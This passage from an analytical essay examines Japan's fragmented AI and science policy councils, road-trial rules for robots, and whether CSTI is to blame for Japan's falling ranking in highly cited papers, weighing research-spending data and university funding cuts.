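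A company with METI funding may still be unable to test its robot, because METI cannot authorise trials on public roads. Takaichi said in June that current rules restrict trials of walking robots on pavements, so investors stay away. The obstacles are the conditions for permission to use a road under the Road Traffic Act, which the police handle, and the robot's status under the law on road vehicles, which is the transport ministry's responsibility.

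The regulatory reform council recommended clarifying both laws, and Takaichi promised to turn its advice into a plan for the cabinet to adopt quickly. If the ministries disagree about the details, the team in the Cabinet Secretariat can try to mediate, and the ministers can take the matter to the new AI and digital council. Because that council is based on a cabinet decision, it has no legal power to overrule the police or the transport ministry. Disputes that its two chairs cannot settle go to the prime minister and the cabinet, as they would have without the council, and CSTI has no role in any of these steps.

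Nakamuro Makiko, a Keio University economist who had served on the regulatory reform council, described this kind of conflict at the new council's first meeting, according to the summary of the official minutes in 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026). She said that a ministry had been leading and promoting investment in physical AI while people on the ground could not get permission for trials, and called these decisions "contradictory". She asked the government to make clear which body is the command tower when several ministries share a subject.

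Her complaint is the best evidence that the present arrangement does harm, since she had seen the process from inside and Takaichi's example matches it. But the conflict she described, between a ministry that promotes robots and authorities that control the roads, is the old problem of ministry silos. The growing number of councils did not cause that problem, although ten years of adding them had not solved it either.

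### Division of labour or fragmentation

Defenders of the arrangement can point to real differences between the councils' tasks. The new council has its own expert panel, which first met on 24 November. It is considering how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals may be done by AI, and who is liable when an AI agent makes a contract, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). These are questions for lawyers, professional bodies and the ministries that regulate them. CSTI would be an odd place to settle them, and a merger would probably push research further down CSTI's agenda.

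The division of work is much less clear in planning the future use of AI. On 1 October, at the Growth Strategy Council, Takaichi asked three ministers for a picture of an AI-driven society, principles for changing the rules, and an action plan, all by the end of the year. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Kihara gave the new council the same three tasks on 22 October, with 2030 as the date for the picture. Four days later, the Cabinet Office's AI strategy panel, which belongs to the other headquarters, discussed a draft picture of government, industry, daily life and crisis management in 2030. The draft came from the panel's secretariat, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026).

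The review of the AI law took a similar route. Takaichi announced it at the AI headquarters in July, and Kihara assigned it again at the new council in October, but its working group comes under the AI strategy panel. In both cases the government seems to be issuing repeated instructions for a single piece of work. This wastes less effort than two competing drafts would, but outsiders cannot easily tell which body is responsible if the work is late or poor. The 2014 review recorded a similar problem in the central offices as a whole.

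The other main reply is that the bodies share their ministers. This overlap increased considerably on 17 September 2026, when Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet. Furukawa Toshiharu became digital minister and also took charge of AI and digital reform, AI strategy, science, space, oceans, cybersecurity, intellectual property and content industries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. In July, Matsumoto Hisashi had been responsible for digital reform and Onoda for science and AI strategy, although she also attended his council, as the attendance list of the デジタル行財政改革会議 (2026) shows.

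Furukawa now co-chairs the new council and also holds two of its four vice-chair seats. Eight people hold its 13 ministerial seats. Furukawa should have little difficulty coordinating the AI headquarters with the Digital Agency, since he is the minister for both.

Putting one minister in charge of several councils is a weaker safeguard than it looks, however. In 2014 Yamamoto was in charge of all six command towers and still had to convene a special council to coordinate them. A prime minister can also split the posts again at the next reshuffle, and a minister with nine posts has limited time for each. Furukawa's portfolio also does not include industry. Akazawa has kept METI and gained a new post for putting AI to use in the economy, so the largest AI budget and the AI strategy still belong to different ministers. Kihara asked the two to work together on robots but did not say which of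 them should decide if they disagree.

The prime minister has the power to decide, and in 2026 she has given most of the direction on AI herself, through whichever council happened to be meeting. This is a form of command, and for AI it may work better than leaving it to CSTI, which could not have changed the traffic rules or METI's budget either. But it also supports the critics in one respect, because she has given her main instructions on the most important new technology outside CSTI, even though she chairs it and its name includes "innovation".

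## Whether falling rankings and low AI investment show that the council failed

Japan ranked fourth in the world for highly cited research papers in 2001–2003, when the council was new, and thirteenth in 2021–2023, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on the seventh Basic Plan. Critics treat the fall as evidence that the command tower failed. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

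1. Japan's research standing has fallen.
2. A command tower exists to prevent this.
3. CSTI had the means to prevent it.
4. A stronger council would have done better.

There is good evidence that Japan's standing fell. The rest of the case that the council failed is harder to establish, and the claim that CSTI had the means to prevent the decline is hard to reconcile with the claim that it needed to be stronger.

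### What the ranking measures

The ranking comes from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), MEXT's research institute, which counts natural-science papers in a commercial database of journals. *被引用数Top10％論文の指標としての特性とその位置づけの変化*, by NISTEP researchers Murakami Akiyoshi and Igami Masatsura (2024), explains that the institute takes the most-cited tenth of papers in each field and year, then adjusts the count to exactly one tenth of all papers. Countries share the credit for joint work, so a paper by one Japanese and one German institution counts as half a paper for each country. NISTEP publishes the figures as three-year averages.

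The table combines figures from The Japan Times (2021), MEXT's institute, and Nippon.com's *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* (2026). The rows come from different editions of the indicators, so small differences between them mean little.

| Years | Japan's top-10% papers per year | World rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 3,787 | 10th |
| 2019–2021 | 3,767 | 13th |
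| 2020–2022 | 3,719 | 13th |
| 2021–2023 | 3,447 | 13th |
| 2022–2024 | 3,163 | 13th |

Japan dropped three places between the first two rows because other countries overtook it, though its number of papers hardly changed. The number then fell by 16% while the rank stayed the same, so anyone looking only at the rank would have thought the decline had stopped when it was getting worse.

Even the number of top-10% papers a country publishes depends partly on other countries. Only a tenth of papers can be in the top 10%, so when Chinese papers take more of those places, other countries' papers drop out. China's count rose from 73,315 a year in 2021–2023 to 84,392 in 2022–2024. Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) reports that in 2021–2023 the number fell in every major country except China and South Korea. But Japan's total output also fell, by about 8% between 2020–2022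 and 2022–2024, to 66,214 papers a year. That would account for roughly half of the fall in its top-10% papers over the same time.

Citation habits in China also distort the ranking. In 2021–2023, 40% of China's top-10% papers received at least 80% of their citations from within China. NISTEP therefore recalculated the ranking using only citations from G7 and OECD countries, and Japan fell from fourth to eighth and then to eleventh over twenty years. An earlier comparison that used only citations from the United States put Japan ninth, according to Science Japan's *Science and Technology Indicators 2024* (2024). Both comparisons show a decline, though a smaller one than in the standard ranking.

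How credit for joint papers is divided affects Japan's number of highly cited papers more than its rank. When each country gets full credit for a joint paper, the number was still increasing in the results NISTEP published in 2023 in *「科学研究のベンチマーキング 2023」を公表します*. Japanese researchers were taking part in more highly cited papers but contributing a smaller share of the work.

Murakami and Igami (2025) warn in *How to Measure Research Capability* that highly cited papers show only one aspect of a country's research. Japan does better on other measures. It came fifth in the Nature Index (2026), a ranking based on papers in selected journals, with output up 9.0% on the year before. It also leads the world in patent families, which are inventions with patent applications in at least two countries, although its share has been falling since the mid-2000s.

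In *Assessing Japan's Innovation Policy Landscape*, Hiraoka (2025) concludes that Japan remains a leading country in innovation but that the quality of its innovation may be declining. Her evidence includes weaker patents and fewer highly cited papers. This seems a fairer description than the drop from fourth to thirteenth alone.

Judging the council also depends on when the decline is taken to have started. In lecture slides published by IFENG (2024), a research institute, Hirasawa dates the stagnation in the quality of Japanese research back 40 years. He measures quality by the share of a country's papers that reach the top tenth, which would be 10% for a country at the world average. By NISTEP's latest count, Japan's share is about 4.8%. Hirasawa also argues that Japan lost comprehensive coordination in the government reorganisation of 2001. That loss may have done damage, but it cannot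 have started the stagnation, which by his dating began about 17 years earlier.

### Spending targets and what they bought

Judging a command tower by research standing is reasonable because the government does so itself. The seventh Basic Plan aims for third place in top-10% papers by 2035 and ties its success to how well the command tower works. Britain held third place in 2022–2024 with 7,696 such papers, so Japan would need about 2.4 times its present number to match it.

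The plan attributes the decline partly to silos in universities and companies. The Cabinet Office's slides describe, for example, departments that keep their own specialists, equipment and data instead of sharing them. This problem is separate from the complaint about ministries, and giving CSTI more power over ministries would not solve it.

The council advises on each Basic Plan, so it is more clearly connected to the plan's spending targets. The table compares the targets for government research spending with the results. The figures come from the slides and, for the sixth plan, from the new plan's review.

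| Plan | Fiscal years | Target (¥ trillion) | Result (¥ trillion) | Result against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1996–2000 | 17 | 17.6 | +4% |
| Second | 2001–2005 | 24 | 21.1 | −12% |
| Third | 2006–2010 | 25 | 21.7 | −13% |
| Fourth | 2011–2015 | 25 | 22.9 | −8% |
| Fifth | 2016–2020 | 26 | 25.9 | about 0% |
| Sixth | 2021–2025 | 30 | 43.6 | +45% |

The government met its spending target before the council existed, then fell short in four consecutive plans, by a total of ¥8.4 trillion. Spending under the fifth plan rises to ¥28.4 trillion if it includes two large funds for green technology and universities. These shortfalls fit the complaint that CSTI could not get the yearly budgets to follow its plans, but they do not show that it set the wrong priorities.

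The sixth plan's ¥43.6 trillion includes money in multi-year funds that projects will spend only during the next plan, so the result is less of a success than it looks. Public and private research spending together probably fell short of the target of about ¥120 trillion. It reached ¥86.3 trillion in the first four years, and the same average over five years would give roughly ¥108 trillion. The final figure may be a little higher because yearly spending was still rising.

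Most of that shortfall is outside the council's control. Businesses accounted for 73% of Japan's research spending in 2022, according to official figures that Hiraoka cites, and they decide how much to spend. CSTI can recommend incentives, and the new plan announces a higher tax credit for companies that work with certified research centres at universities.

The government's target for 2026 to 2030 is ¥60 trillion, twice the previous one, partly because it now counts tax breaks, state lending and grants from the returns on its university fund. Under the old definition the target is ¥45 trillion, only 3% more than the sixth plan's result. The combined target of ¥180 trillion is far more ambitious, about two thirds above the pace of the past four years.

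Although overall funding grew, research spending at universities, which produce about three quarters of Japan's papers, has been roughly flat since 2000, according to the Basic Plan, while other major countries increased theirs. NISTEP's 2026 indicators show some growth since the early 2020s. The share of working time academics spent on research also fell slightly, from 32.9% in fiscal 2017 to 32.2% in fiscal 2022, while administration and similar duties took more. The plan sets a target of 50% at the leading research universities by 2030, but universities, rather than CSTI, control how much administrative work their staff do.

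Papers published in 2022–2024 often depend on work that began years earlier, so it is too soon to tell from the latest ranking whether the sixth plan's extra money has helped.

### AI and venture capital

The gap in venture capital is much wider than the gap in research spending. According to the Basic Plan, venture capital firms invested about ¥43 trillion in the United States, ¥11 trillion in Europe and ¥1 trillion in Japan in 2025. These figures leave out China and cover every industry, so they are only a rough guide to AI, but they do show how little private capital is available to Japanese AI start-ups at home.

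METI's budget for AI and semiconductors alone, about ¥1.2 trillion in fiscal 2026, exceeds Japan's total venture capital investment in 2025, but CSTI has little say over that budget.

CSTI's influence on private AI investment is weaker still. Investors care about whether a company can grow and whether they can sell their shares in it. The council can suggest tax changes or more public purchasing from start-ups, but other parts of the government have to carry them out. Japan did meet some of the sixth plan's goals for new companies, producing 51 large ventures by fiscal 2024, more than the target. But the companies have not attracted capital on an American or European scale.

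AI research is closer to the council's field. In 2024, 7.4% of Japan's papers concerned AI, which ranked tenth among the major countries. The plan's target is fifth place by 2030. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, held fifth place with 9.5%. Reaching that level would show that Japanese researchers had turned towards AI, but it would be weak evidence that Japan could compete with American companies.

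Low AI investment is therefore weak evidence against CSTI in particular. It may be evidence against the government's economic policy as a whole, or against the way it has divided AI strategy among several councils.

### Other explanations for the decline

Growth abroad explains a good deal of Japan's fall in the rankings. According to MEXT's data collection of February 2026, government science budgets in 2024 were ¥31.4 trillion in China, ¥19.5 trillion in the United States and ¥8.4 trillion in Japan. Japan's budget was the highest of the major countries as a share of the economy, so unwillingness to spend was hardly the problem. Hiraoka accepts that rapid growth elsewhere could explain Japan's lower rankings for research spending and numbers of researchers, but she doubts that it fully explains such a steep fall in highly cited papers.

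She puts more weight on the 2004 reform that turned the national universities into separate corporations, part of a wider effort to make government cheaper and more efficient. The state also cut their block grants, their basic income for salaries and running costs, by 1% a year for about ten years. By 2019 the grants were 11% lower than in 2005. Universities had to look for other income. Competitive grants pay only for temporary posts, so universities had less money for permanent ones. They also cut support staff, which left academics with more paperwork.

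Academics spent 46.5% of their working time on research in 2002, and the largest drop in that share came between then and 2008, which broadly fits the timing of the reform. Hiraoka cites a study by Kikuchi, covering papers from 1999 to 2009, which found that the reform reduced the quality and quantity of national universities' research. The declines were largest in medicine, and some fields had none.

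She observes that Japan's ranking began to slide in about 2004 or 2005. But many papers published in 2005 would have reported work that started before the reform, so the reform cannot easily explain the first part of the slide. Other countries also moved from block grants to competitive funding, with mixed results. She cites a study of EU countries that found competitive funding had no significant effect on the share of papers in the top tenth.

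NISTEP's statistical analysis supports a more gradual account. It links the fall in university papers between the mid-2000s and the early 2010s to lost research time, and the stagnation of the 2010s to flat researcher numbers and spending. Because the analysis concerns the number of papers, it cannot directly show why fewer of them are highly cited.

In August 2026 the national universities asked MEXT for a large increase in the block grants. They said recent and expected increases would get them through the immediate crisis, but that they needed more to cover rising prices and wages and to buy new equipment for young researchers.

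The Basic Plans themselves deserve some of the blame for researchers' poor career prospects. The first plan, which predates the council, created temporary posts for 10,000 postdoctoral researchers and introduced fixed-term contracts. The second, for 2001 to 2005, spread those contracts more widely when there were already too few permanent jobs for people finishing doctorates. The number of new doctoral students fell from 18,232 in 2003 to 14,976 in 2019, but has since risen to 16,212. Hiraoka concludes that the plans undermined their own aim of producing more researchers.

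Companies made the problem worse by hiring few people with doctorates. Many recruiters thought such people inflexible or too specialised, and only 4.6% of company researchers have a doctorate, according to MEXT. Hiraoka criticises successive plans for merely hoping that companies would change. Companies had also been withdrawing from basic research since about 1995, six years before the council was founded, and they now publish less than half as many papers as at their peak. In 2023 they spent ¥16.1 trillion on research but gave universities only ¥102.8 billion for joint projects, equivalent to about 0.6% of that sum.

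### How far the council can be blamed

Critics cannot fully maintain both that CSTI lacked authority over ministries and that it is to blame for Japan's weak research performance. The less authority it had, the less its decisions can explain that performance. If it could not protect the block grants, the ministries and cabinets that cut them bear most of the responsibility for the results.

One reply is that the council's lack of authority was itself the failure. Hiraoka's account gives this some support. University reform and the Basic Plans worked against each other. Until the sixth plan began in 2021, MEXT also had almost sole responsibility for young researchers' careers, though it had few links with business. A coordinator able to get MEXT, METI and the Finance Ministry to agree on one policy might have noticed the conflict sooner and addressed it.

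The prime minister would still have chaired a stronger council. The university reform took effect under Koizumi, who took an active interest in the council but also wanted a smaller state. A more powerful council under him seems at least as likely to have carried out the cuts efficiently as to have stopped them. More authority would have helped only if the people using it had wanted to protect university research.

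CSTI is easier to fault for work that needed no power over ministries. Hiraoka notes that the Basic Plans had no clear, measurable targets until the fifth, which began in 2016, so for 15 years the council had little basis for judging which policies were working. It could also have warned that fixed-term contracts were driving people away from doctorates, a problem that was evident by the mid-2000s. Neither failure comes close to explaining the fall from fourth place to thirteenth, but the council's main job was to give advice, and both tasks were part of that job.
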